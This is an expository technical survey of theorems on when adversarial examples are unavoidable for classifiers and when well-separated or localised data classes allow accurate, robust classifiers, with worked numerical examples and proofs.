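A classifier's mistakes usually cover much less than half of the data. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) handles such small sets by expanding them twice. Let $\alpha(r)$ be the largest probability that can lie further than $r$ from a set of probability at least one half. Suppose a set $E$ has probability greater than $\alpha(r)$, and let $S$ be the points further than $r$ from $E$. If $S$ had probability at least one half, then at most $\alpha(r)$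 of the probability could lie further than $r$ from $S$. But all of $E$ lies further than $r$ from $S$, and $E$ has probability greater than $\alpha(r)$, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the probability lies within $r$ of $E$, and expanding by a further $r'$ reaches all but at most $\alpha(r')$ of it.

If a set covers 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions, at least half of the sphere lies within a distance of 0.13 of the set, and at least 99% lies within 0.26. For a round cap, the shape that stays furthest from the other points, the distance needed to reach 99% is about 0.21.

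### Theorems that start from a mistake

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper often cited by its earlier title *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Half of the data lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point came from. They prove that if a classifier mislabels a fraction $s$ of the inner sphere, with $s$ at most one half, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most of the order of

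$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-s)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-s)$ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $s$. In 500 dimensions this formula gives 0.10 for an error of 1% and 0.23 for an error of one in ten million.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. They searched for mistakes with an attack that moves a point only along its own sphere, which keeps the true label the same and avoids the dispute over definitions. The attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

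They also trained 60 models of three designs, from a small network to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. At every stage of training where they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest mistake was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. So on this task, these networks could have become much more robust only by making fewer mistakes, since rearranging the same number would have helped little.

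Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument to any distribution for which $\alpha(r)$ falls quickly. Their examples include Gaussian distributions, the uniform distribution on a cube, random permutations and any list of independent features. In the last case, distance is the number of features changed. With 10,000 independent features and an error of 1%, their inequality implies that changing 304 features is enough to cause a mistake on 99% of inputs, regardless of what the features are or which inputs were misclassified to begin with.

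This theorem uses the error-region definition and requires the whole data distribution to be concentrated. It therefore doesn't apply to two equally frequent classes separated by a wide gap, because expanding one class by less than the gap never reaches the other.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, avoids the restriction by treating each class separately and judging predictions by the original label. The paper assumes that each class satisfies a transport inequality with some noise level $\sigma$. Under this inequality, the class can be turned into any other distribution by moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is their relative entropy. A Gaussian class whose features are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies it.

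The proof is short. Let $s > 0$ be the probability that the classifier mislabels a point of the class, and let $a$ be the probability that a point is safe, meaning further than $r$ from every input that the classifier gives another label. Restricting a distribution to a set of probability $p$ gives a relative entropy of $\ln(1/p)$. Moving the mislabelled part of the class onto the safe part takes a distance of at least $r$, and going by way of the whole class gives

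$$r \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/s)} + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/a)}.$$

Solving for $a$ shows that once $r$ exceeds the critical radius $r_c = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/s)}$, the robust accuracy on the class is at most

$$e^{-(r-r_c)^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and an error of 1%, the critical radius is 3.0, and at radius 6 the robust accuracy is at most 1.2%. If the class has 10,000 features, a typical point lies 100 from the class centre, so a change of 6 is small by comparison.

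(Dohmatob also states a version for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations in which the critical radius shrinks by a further factor of $\sqrt d$. This cannot hold for every classifier. If the mistakes are all the inputs whose first feature exceeds some value, the attacker has to move that one feature just as far under either norm.)

### Between a tiny error and none

All three theorems work by expanding the set of points a classifier gets wrong, so they apply only to classifiers that make mistakes. On the concentric spheres, a classifier that labels points by whether they are more than 1.15 from the centre makes no mistakes, and no perturbation smaller than 0.15 can fool it. Dohmatob acknowledges that "the theory fails for perfect classifiers" in a slide from a later talk, *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2019). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the concentric-spheres result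 as covering even an optimal classifier, but the classifier with a threshold at 1.15 is a counterexample.

These theorems assume some error, so they don't apply at zero error, but zero error doesn't guarantee robustness. A threshold at 1.0001 also labels both spheres perfectly, yet an attacker can cross it from the inner sphere with a change only slightly larger than 0.0001.

Reducing an already small error rate helps surprisingly little. In Dohmatob's formula, reducing the error from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ raises the critical radius only from $5.3\sigma$ to $7.4\sigma$, although the radius is infinite at zero error. The transition to zero error is gradual in one sense, because for any fixed dimension and radius, the theorem stops applying below some positive error rate. But that rate falls exponentially with dimension. For the concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues' formula allows an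 average distance of 0.15 once the error on the inner sphere is below about 0.04% in 500 dimensions, but in 5,000 dimensions the error must be below about $10^{-26}$.

Mahloujifar and colleagues consider families of distributions scaled so that typical distances stay fixed as the dimension grows. For these families, the perturbation needed to reach a mistake shrinks to zero with increasing dimension unless the error rate falls exponentially. No test could distinguish an error rate that small from zero. This gives the geometric argument much of its force, since people can only build classifiers by training and testing them, and on hard tasks those classifiers make mistakes.

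One of Gilmer and colleagues' networks shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still fragile. It has a single hidden layer that squares its inputs, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In suitably rotated coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_d$, it assigns a point to the inner sphere when

$$\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1.$$

The network labels both spheres correctly when every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies strictly between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. When it was trained on new points at every step, all 500 coefficients met this condition, so an attacker could find no misclassified point on either sphere.

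The model trained on only a million points and got 325 of the 500 coefficients wrong, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error at about $10^{-20}$. On the inner sphere, the sum is an average of the coefficients weighted by $z_i^2$. A random point spreads its weight over all coordinates, so coefficients that are too small offset those that are too large, but an attacker can shift the weight onto the coordinates whose coefficients are too large.

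Gilmer and colleagues also started the network at a perfect solution and trained it further. Its average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. Training minimises average loss and does not directly penalise rare mistakes.

Their results on handwritten digits give the geometric argument less support. For MNIST, they constructed a set that contains about 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest mistake was only 1.3. The images vary much more in some directions than in others, so mistakes at the far end of a high-variation direction can be both rare and far from most images. An error rate near 1% therefore does not force mistakes to be as close as 1.3 on these data, and the network's fragility must have some further cause.

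### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

A theorem can cover a classifier that makes no mistakes by expanding the region that it assigns to other labels. Even a perfect classifier has such a region if there is more than one class. An input close to that region is vulnerable under the original-label definition.

Shafahi and colleagues apply this idea to the unit cube, which contains every image whose pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the class has a probability density no greater than $U$ anywhere and that the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube. A random member of the class is then misclassified or open to an $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $r$ with probability at least

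$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

This is the corrected form given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Shafahi and colleagues' statement has $2\pi r^2$ in the exponent, but their proof supports only $\pi r^2$.

The proof relates the cube to Gaussian space. Applying the Gaussian distribution function $\Phi$ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives a uniform point in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least $\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.5$. Points within $\sqrt{2\pi}\,r$ of each other in Gaussian space therefore map to points within $r$ of each other in the cube. The other labels cover at least half of the cube, so by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality the part further than $r$ from them has volume at most $1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,r)$, which is no more than $e^{-\pi r^2}/(2\pi r)$. Multiplying this bound by $U$ gives an upper limit on the probability that a member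 of the class is safe.

For $U = 1$ and $r = 2$, dividing $e^{-4\pi} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ by $4\pi \approx 12.6$ gives $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$, so at most three points in ten million are safe. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, two random points are typically about 23 apart, and a perturbation of size 2 spread evenly changes each coordinate by about 0.036.

A class with density 1 everywhere fills the whole cube, so it overlaps with every other class. If two classes instead each fill half of the cube, then $U = 2$ and the Bayes error is zero, so a perfect classifier is possible. But for at least one of the classes, fewer than six points in ten million are safe at radius 2. With only two classes, the theorem may cover just one of them, because the classifier can assign more than half of the cube to the other.

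Bounding the density also implies that the classes are close together. A class with density at most $U$ occupies a volume of at least $1/U$, and large sets in a high-dimensional cube cannot be far apart. By the same Gaussian argument, two classes that each fill a tenth of the cube are at most 1.02 apart, whatever the dimension. Zero robust error at radius $r$ requires a gap of $2r$ between classes, so it is impossible for these classes at any radius above 0.51.

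The theorem is much weaker for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The formula is the same, but the radii of interest are well below 1. At 8/255, a common choice for images, the right-hand side is negative even for $U = 1$, so the bound is vacuous. Shafahi and colleagues point to sets that expand almost as slowly as the formula allows, so a better proof could not improve the bound much. They obtain a stronger result for attacks that may change a limited number of pixel values by any amount. With $U = 1$ and 3,072 values, changing at most 150 of them is enough to cause misclassification for more than 99.8% of the class.

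### How a high density empties the bound

Shafahi and colleagues' bound is also uninformative if $U$ is too large, which can easily happen in high dimensions. Suppose a class is uniform on a smaller cube with side 0.9. The cube's volume is $0.9^d$, so the class's density $U$ is $(1/0.9)^d$, or about $10^{140}$ for 3,072 dimensions. The factor of $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ at radius 2 is nowhere near small enough to offset this. The bound becomes informative only at a radius of about 10, equivalent to changing each coordinate by about 0.18.

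The general calculation is just as simple. Let the density grow like $e^{\lambda d}$ and let the attacker's mean squared change per number be $\gamma$, so that $r = \sqrt{\gamma d}$. The safe probability is then at most

$$\frac{e^{-d(\pi\gamma - \lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{\gamma d}}.$$

This expression goes to zero as the dimension grows if $\pi\gamma$ is greater than $\lambda$, so nearly every point is open to attack, but it grows without limit if $\pi\gamma$ is smaller than $\lambda$, and the bound then gives no information. Pal and colleagues base their reply on localised classes, which have nearly all their probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find signs of such localisation in real images.

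A class can still be vulnerable when the theorem's bound is vacuous. If two classes each fill half of the cube with side 0.9, we can stretch that cube to full size and apply the theorem again with $U = 2$. At radius 1.8 in the original units, at least one class again has fewer than six safe points in ten million. Vulnerability depends on the distance between the classes relative to their spread, and the maximum density is a poor measure of that.

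Shafahi and colleagues show that higher dimension does not by itself make adversarial examples harder to avoid. They enlarge each MNIST image by replacing every pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension by $b^2$. If every classifier of the small images is open to attack at radius $r$ with some probability, then every classifier of the large images is open to attack at radius $br$ with at least the same probability, and conversely. To prove this, they turn a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by first enlarging the images or averaging over each block. Enlarging an image also multiplies its norm by $b$, so the perturbation needed to fool every classifier stays the same size relative to the image.

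Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that this is because the CIFAR-10 classes are more spread out and so have lower densities. The comparison is good evidence that dimension alone does not explain the difference in robustness. It does not establish that density does, because the experiment did not measure density and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

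### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator produces each image from $k$ independent Gaussian numbers, as many image-generating networks do. They make no assumption about density in the space of images. The generator must be smooth. In the simplest case it has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so changing the $k$ numbers by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$.

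Any classifier of the images divides the Gaussian space into regions, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them directly. If no predicted label has more than half of the probability, a change of size at most $r$ alters the prediction for a share of images of at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-r^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At $r = 2L$ this is 83%. If the images are scaled to the same average length as the Gaussian vectors, about $\sqrt k$, and $L = 1$, the perturbation is 20% of that length for $k = 100$ and 2% for $k = 10{,}000$. None of these figures depends on the number of pixels.

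More classes make the attacker's task easier. At $r = L$, the full version of the theorem guarantees that an attacker can change the prediction for 68% of images when the classifier predicts two labels equally often, and for 89% when it predicts ten labels equally often.

The theorem counts changed predictions, and the generator can also produce the perturbed image. For a perfect classifier, the attack therefore turns a genuine image of one class into a genuine image of another. The new image is an adversarial example when judged by the original label, but not under the error-region definition, because the classifier labels it correctly. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if natural images came from a smooth generator with many Gaussian inputs, small changes would fool people too. So if people are robust to small changes, natural images do not come from such a generator.

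The argument's premise fails if real image classes are separated by gaps. A generator with a Lipschitz constant is continuous, so its images form one connected set, which cannot be divided into classes with gaps between them. Fawzi and colleagues also allow generators that jump. If an arbitrarily small change in the Gaussian numbers can change the image by up to $J$, the bound applies only to perturbations larger than $J$. When jumps of that size separate the classes, the bound does not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust to smaller changes.

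| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Adversarial example judged by | Covers zero error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two concentric spheres | Some error on the inner sphere | True label, which the attack leaves unchanged | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrated as a whole | Error greater than $\alpha(r)$ | New point's true label | No |
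| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies the transport inequality | Some error on the class | Original label | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Class density at most $U$ on the unit cube | Gives the class at most half of the cube | Original label | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of Gaussian numbers | No predicted label has more than half of the probability | Changed prediction | Yes |

### Networks with random weights

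Concentration of measure also applies to a network's weights. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) considers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an input. Each position holds a list of $q$ numbers, called channels. The network outputs a single number whose sign gives the label.

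The main theorem requires the first layer to have random weights whose distribution does not change under rotation, as with the usual Gaussian initialization. The later layers can be of any kind if they are independent of the first, and every layer must use an odd activation function, meaning $\sigma(-t) = -\sigma(t)$. Fix an input, an even number of channels $q$ and a number $\tau$. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$ over the random weights, either the output is exactly zero or a perturbation of at most $\tau/\sqrt{q-2}$ times the input's length reverses the output's sign. With 10,000 channels and $\tau = 10$, the probability is at least 91% and the perturbation is at most about 10% of the input's length.

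The proof moves the randomness from the weights to the input. Rotating the channels of the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights in the opposite direction, which leaves their distribution unchanged. A fixed input to a random network therefore behaves like a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. Because the activations are odd, negating the input negates the output, so neither sign can occur for more than half of the rotations. Concentration of measure also holds on the set of all rotations, so most rotations are close to one that gives the opposite sign.

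A second theorem covers networks of fixed depth with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers by zero. It requires random weights in every layer.

The probability in both theorems is over the weights, with no data distribution or true label. The theorems therefore show that most networks with randomly drawn weights are fragile at a given input. Training and deliberate design both aim to find exceptional networks, and neither theorem rules out a robust one among them. The bound also depends on the number of channels, not pixels. A colour image has three channels, far too few for the bound to be useful, although Daniely also covers fully connected networks by treating the whole input as the channels of a single position.

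## The case that well-separated classes allow both

Most classifiers with random weights are fragile, but the limit on what is possible depends on the best classifier. When class supports are more than $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest support has zero standard error and zero robust error. Yang and colleagues express this rule through scores that change slowly from point to point. This makes the rule more like a neural network, which also computes a score for each class and picks the best.

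### A score for each class

Let $X_i$ be the support of class $i$, and let $\text{dist}(x, X_i)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $X_i$. The score of class $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X_i)}{r},$$

and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

To see how fast a score can change, take two points $x$ and $x'$, and let $z$ be the point of $X_i$ nearest to $x'$. By the triangle inequality,

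$$\text{dist}(x, X_i) \le \|x - z\| \le \|x - x'\| + \text{dist}(x', X_i).$$

The same holds with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged, so the two distances differ by at most $\|x-x'\|$ and the two scores by at most $\|x-x'\|/r$. The score therefore has Lipschitz constant $1/r$, so a perturbation of size $r$ changes it by at most 1.

At a data point of class $y$, the score of $y$ is 0 and every other score is above 2. After a perturbation of size at most $r$, the score of $y$ is at most 1 and every other score is above 1. The classifier picks $y$ in both cases, so its standard error and robust error at radius $r$ are both zero.

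This proof uses only the lead of 2 at each data point and the limit on how fast scores change nearby. The same guarantee therefore holds for any scores with these two properties, including those of a trained network.

The theorem holds for any norm, any number of classes and any dimension. It does not contradict the geometric theorems about perfect classifiers, because the classes in those theorems lie too close together for it to apply. Yang and colleagues point out that the weak-feature distribution of Tsipras and colleagues has no gap between classes either.

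In a small example in the plane, class A is uniform on the horizontal segment from $(0,0)$ to $(4,0)$, and class B is uniform on the vertical segment from $(2,1)$ to $(2,5)$. The gap is 1, so a Euclidean radius of $r = 0.4$ is small enough. The point of A closest to B is $(2,0)$, which has scores of 0 for A and $1/0.4 = 2.5$ for B. An attacker who pushes it up to $(2, 0.4)$ raises A's score to 1 and lowers B's to 1.5, so the label is still A. The decision boundary crosses the gap at $(2, 0.5)$, curves up on both sides along a parabola to $(1,1)$ and $(3,1)$, and continues diagonally from there. It never comes closer than 0.5 to either class.

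### From supports to samples

Computing these scores requires knowing both segments exactly, but in practice only a sample is available. A simple substitute for the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training point. This gives the nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns each input the label of the closest training point.

The two rules differ on a finite sample. Suppose the training set contains the A points $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ and the B point $(2,1)$. The point $(2,0)$ is at distance 1 from all three, so even a tiny upward shift gives it the label B.

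A denser sample solves the problem. Let $G$ be the gap between the classes, and suppose that every data point has a training point of its own class within distance $t$. After a perturbation of size $r$, the input is at most $t + r$ from that training point and at least $G - r$ from every training point of another class. The perturbation therefore cannot change the predicted label if $t < G - 2r$, and in the example $G - 2r = 0.2$. If we cut each segment into 20 pieces of length 0.2, a training point in every piece is enough, and 200 random points per class achieve this with probability above 99.8%.

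Segments are an easy case because the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions a class spreads over. If a class fills a 20-dimensional cube with side 1, it takes more than $10^{15}$ training points to have one within 0.2 of every point in the cube.

With unlimited data, the nearest-neighbour rule achieves both robustness and zero standard error on separated classes. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, study classifiers that take a weighted vote among the training labels, such as the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives equal weight to the $k$ closest training points. They show that such a classifier reaches 100% robust accuracy in the limit, at every radius below $r$, if the weight it gives to distant training points vanishes as the sample grows, even at the worst point an attacker can reach. An input perturbed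 by less than $r$ is more than $r$ away from every other class, so once distant points have no weight, only training points from its own class affect the vote. The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule meets this condition if $k$ becomes a negligible share of the sample, and so do smooth weights that fall off quickly with distance, such as Gaussian ones.

A classifier can be accurate on well-separated classes without being robust. A histogram classifier divides space into cells, splits the crowded ones and takes a majority vote in each. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri place the positive class on $[0, 0.25)$ and the negative class on $(0.5, 1]$. The cell between them contains no data, so it keeps the default negative label. At radius 0.1, an attacker can push every positive point that lies above 0.15 into that cell. With equally frequent classes, standard accuracy approaches 100% as the sample grows, but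 robust accuracy stays at 80%.

They also tested both methods on two interlocking crescents in the plane, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.1. As the sample grew, the nearest-neighbour rule's robust accuracy approached 100%, while the histogram's fell to about 50%. They conclude that, for methods of this kind, adversarial examples arise mostly from the training algorithm. The evidence backs this conclusion for separated data in few dimensions, where a sample can cover the supports of the classes.

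### Noisy labels and pruning

Even a little label noise makes the nearest-neighbour rule vulnerable to attack. If the classes are far apart but 1% of labels are wrong at random, the rule's standard error approaches only 2% as the training set grows. But once 500 training points lie within $r$ of an input, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them has a wrong label, and an attacker can make the rule misclassify the input by moving it onto that point.

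*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves that for every fixed $k$, the distance from an input to a change in the $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier's label shrinks to zero as the sample grows, if the data have a density and both labels are possible around the input. Any small neighbourhood eventually contains so many separate clusters of $k$ training points that, by chance, all $k$ labels are positive in one cluster and negative in another. A fixed $k$ does not cause this problem where the labels are certain.

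One remedy is a larger $k$. Wang and colleagues show that if $k$ is at least of the order of $\sqrt{dn \log n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, the average label is reliable in all neighbourhoods at once, and the rule becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is. For a million training points in ten dimensions, this means about 12,000 neighbours, up to a constant factor. They consider such values impractically large and leave open whether a smaller $k$ would be enough. Even a rule that matches the Bayes classifier may not be robust, since the Bayes classifier can have a robust error as high as 100%, as in the example with alternating stripes.

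Another remedy is to clean the training set and then use a single neighbour. Wang and colleagues first mark the training points whose labels agree with a clear local majority, both at the point itself and at all training points nearby. They keep all marked points and delete as few others as possible, so that the remaining points of opposite classes are more than a chosen distance $s$ apart. The nearest-neighbour rule on this set is robust to perturbations of almost $s/2$ at inputs that lie in dense regions and well inside the area where one label dominates. (They give the radius as almost $s$, but the boundary between two training points barely more than $s$ apart is only about $s/2$ from each.)

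Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, drop the marking step. Their method, adversarial pruning, deletes the fewest training points needed to leave opposite classes more than $2r$ apart. The deleted points are the smallest set that includes an endpoint of every edge in the graph joining opposite-class points at most $2r$ apart. The share of the sample deleted therefore equals the lowest possible robust error on that sample.

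In the example with 1% label noise, pruning a large sample deletes about 1% of it, essentially the mislabeled points. In the island example at radius 0.2, pruning deletes the training points on the island, about 0.5% of the sample. The best robust classifier likewise gives the island the same label as its surroundings.

For two classes, a standard matching algorithm quickly finds the smallest set of points to delete. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact algorithm is known, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. Any pruning that removes all the lines separates the classes, so a suboptimal one only discards extra data.

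Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove the guarantee that adversarial pruning lacked. For any distribution, including those with overlapping classes, pruning followed by the nearest-neighbour rule does as well in the limit, at every radius below $r$, as the best possible classifier does at $r$. On a noisy version of the crescents, at radius 0.09, this combination had a robust accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 70% for a histogram trained on the pruned data.

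### Robustness requires localised classes

Nearest-neighbour theory assumes a gap between the classes and builds a classifier from it. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, also ask what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. Their inputs lie in the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, and the attacker can move each input a Euclidean distance of up to $r$.

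Their theorem is that if some classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta$, then at least one class has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ in a set of volume at most

$$C e^{-dr},$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. In other words, the class is localised. If there are $K$ equally frequent classes, all of them are localised, with $K\delta$ in place of $\delta$.

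The proof uses the part of a region that remains after removing a layer of thickness $r$ from its edge. Since the robust error is an average over classes, at least one class has robust error at most $\delta$. Let $A$ be the region with that class's label, and let $A_r$ be the set of points whose surrounding ball of radius $r$ lies entirely in $A$. The attacker succeeds at every point outside $A_r$, so $A_r$ has probability at least $1-\delta$ under that class's distribution.

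The volume of $A_r$ follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. If we add every point of one set to every point of another, the $d$-th root of the resulting volume is at least the sum of the $d$-th roots of the two original volumes. Adding a ball of radius $r$ to $A_r$ gives a set inside $A$. With $B$ for the unit ball,

$$\text{Vol}(A)^{1/d} \ge \text{Vol}(A_r)^{1/d} + r\,\text{Vol}(B)^{1/d}.$$

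Because $A$ lies inside $B$, we can replace $\text{Vol}(B)$ on the right with $\text{Vol}(A)$. Rearranging gives

$$\text{Vol}(A_r) \le (1-r)^d\,\text{Vol}(A) \le e^{-dr}\,\text{Vol}(A).$$

In 3,072 dimensions, a layer of thickness 0.01 just inside the boundary takes up all but $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the region's volume, so a class at least 0.01 from the boundary must fit in that remaining fraction.

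The bound depends on the classifier through $C$, and a constant classifier makes it nearly vacuous. If 95% of the images are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5% at every radius, however widely the dog images are spread. For this classifier, the region $A$ is the whole ball.

The exponential factor should also be read with caution because Pal and colleagues assume that no perturbation can take a data point out of the ball. This assumption alone confines every class to a ball of radius $1-r$, which has only $(1-r)^d$ of the full ball's volume. The theorem tightens this bound only by the ratio of the full ball's volume to that of $A$, which is two if $A$ fills half the ball.

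The cube argument of Shafahi and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion without this assumption, for any label that covers at most half of the cube. So robustness to large enough perturbations requires localised classes, except for a class whose label covers most of the space.

### Localised and separated classes are enough

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be localised in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class $k$ must have a set $S_k$ that contains at least $1-\delta$ of its probability, and at most $\gamma$ of the class's probability may lie within $2r$ of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most $\delta + \gamma$.

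The classifier gives label $k$ to every point within $r$ of $S_k$, unless the point is also within $r$ of another class's set. The remaining points can get any label. A point of class $k$ that lies in $S_k$ and more than $2r$ from all the other sets keeps the label $k$ after any perturbation of size at most $r$, because it stays within $r$ of $S_k$ and more than $r$ from the others. Such points make up at least a fraction $1-\delta-\gamma$ of each class.

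When $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are zero, the robust error is zero, as in the theorem of Yang and colleagues. Unlike theirs, the new version tolerates rare exceptions. A support includes every region where data can occur, however rarely, so one stray image in a billion can close the gap between two supports. We can leave that image out of the sets $S_k$, which adds only about a billionth to the robust error. In the island example, we can leave the island out of B's set, and the resulting classifier has the minimum robust error of 0.5%.

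This proof uses only the separation between the sets, not their volume. Small volume still matters indirectly, because large sets in a high-dimensional space cannot be far apart.

The midpoint argument applies to any two classes less than $2r$ apart, so it rules out Pal and colleagues' suggestion that a better construction might need a distance of only $r$ instead of $2r$.

These existence results assume that the sets $S_k$ are given, and they include no efficient method for finding them from data. The sets of all dog images and all cat images may be far apart and still have shapes too complicated to compute. Pal and colleagues suggest that deep learning finds approximations to such sets that are good enough for a small standard error but too rough to prevent adversarial examples.

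### A cap on the sphere

Pal and colleagues construct an example on the unit sphere to show how localised data escape the inevitability theorems. Distances are measured along the surface. Points in class 1 have distances from a pole $P$ that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere, and the classes are equally frequent.

The density of class 1 grows without limit near $P$, which makes the lower bound of Shafahi and colleagues on the sphere vacuous, just as a high density does to their bound on the cube. A plane that cuts the sphere at distance 0.1 from $P$ separates the classes perfectly, and Pal and colleagues describe this half-space classifier as robust.

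The classifier is robust only to very small perturbations, because the classes touch. At a radius $r$ below 0.1, an attacker can push a share $r/0.1$ of class 1 across the boundary and almost none of class 2. The robust error is therefore about $5r$, or 5% at radius 0.01 and 25% at radius 0.05.

Moving the plane makes the example much more convincing. Nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from the pole, which leaves a wide, almost empty region around the cap. Suppose the classifier gives label 1 to everything within 0.6 of $P$. Then no point of class 1 is open to attack at radius 0.5, and on a sphere in 100 dimensions, only about one in a million points of class 2 is.

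Moving the boundary from 0.1 introduces a standard error of less than $10^{-26}$. Keeping the standard error at exactly zero requires leaving the boundary at 0.1, which gives a robust error of 25% at one tenth of that radius. Nearly all of the conflict here comes from requiring zero standard error rather than an undetectably small one.

### Data near subspaces

Classes can even intersect and still allow a low robust error, if little data lies near the intersection. In another example from Pal and colleagues, each class fills a thin slab of a cube with side 2. Class 1 is uniform over the points whose first coordinate is within $w/2$ of zero, and class 2 is uniform over those whose second coordinate is within $w/2$ of zero. The classifier they construct has a robust error of at most $w/2 + 2r$. With $w = r = 0.01$, this bound is 2.5%, and all the errors occur near the intersection of the slabs.

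For data of this general kind, they also construct a classifier that uses training points instead of known sets. They assume that each class lies near its own low-dimensional subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and that the training points lie exactly on these subspaces. The classifier expresses an input as a combination of a few training points and predicts its label by a vote among their labels.

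Each training point $s_i$ defines two parallel hyperplanes, $s_i \cdot v = 1$ and $s_i \cdot v = -1$. The hyperplanes from all the training points enclose a convex shape with flat faces. The classifier multiplies the input by a constant $\lambda$, finds the nearest point of the shape and takes a vote among the training points whose hyperplanes meet there. Inputs that project onto the same face get the same vote, so an attack can change the label only by moving the projection to a different face.

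Suppose class A lies on the horizontal axis and class B on the vertical axis, with training points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The walls form a square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the input $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,0)$, and the nearest point of the square is on the right-hand wall, which belongs to class A. The same holds for every input whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Therefore, an attacker can move the input to the right by any distance without changing its label, but moving it up by 0.5 is enough to produce a tie.

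The method guarantees that the label stays the same, but not that it is correct. On MNIST digits, with 10,000 training images, the vote was right about 97% of the time. Pal and colleagues compared the method with randomised smoothing, a standard defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Attacks confined to the regions where their own classifier is guaranteed to keep its label reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy to chance at an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.4, with images scaled to length 1. The guaranteed regions therefore extend well beyond small balls in some directions, but the comparison does not measure robustness to attacks in arbitrary directions. For CIFAR-10, they applied the method to features computed by another network, which an attacker might be able to fool instead.

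### Attacks on a few pixels

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) extends both theorems to an attacker who may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. The sufficient condition holds for any distance measure, with the same construction.

For the necessary condition, they use a concentration inequality on the unit cube, with no assumption that the data stay away from the boundary. If some classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta$ against changes to $m$ of $n$ pixels, at least one class has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ in a set of volume at most

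$$\frac{e^{-m^2/n}}{1-V},$$

where $V$ is the share of the cube that gets the class's label. For a constant classifier $V$ is 1, and the bound disappears altogether. It is also weak for small attacks. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so with $V = 1/2$ the bound falls below the volume of the whole cube only when the attacker can change at least 24 of them.

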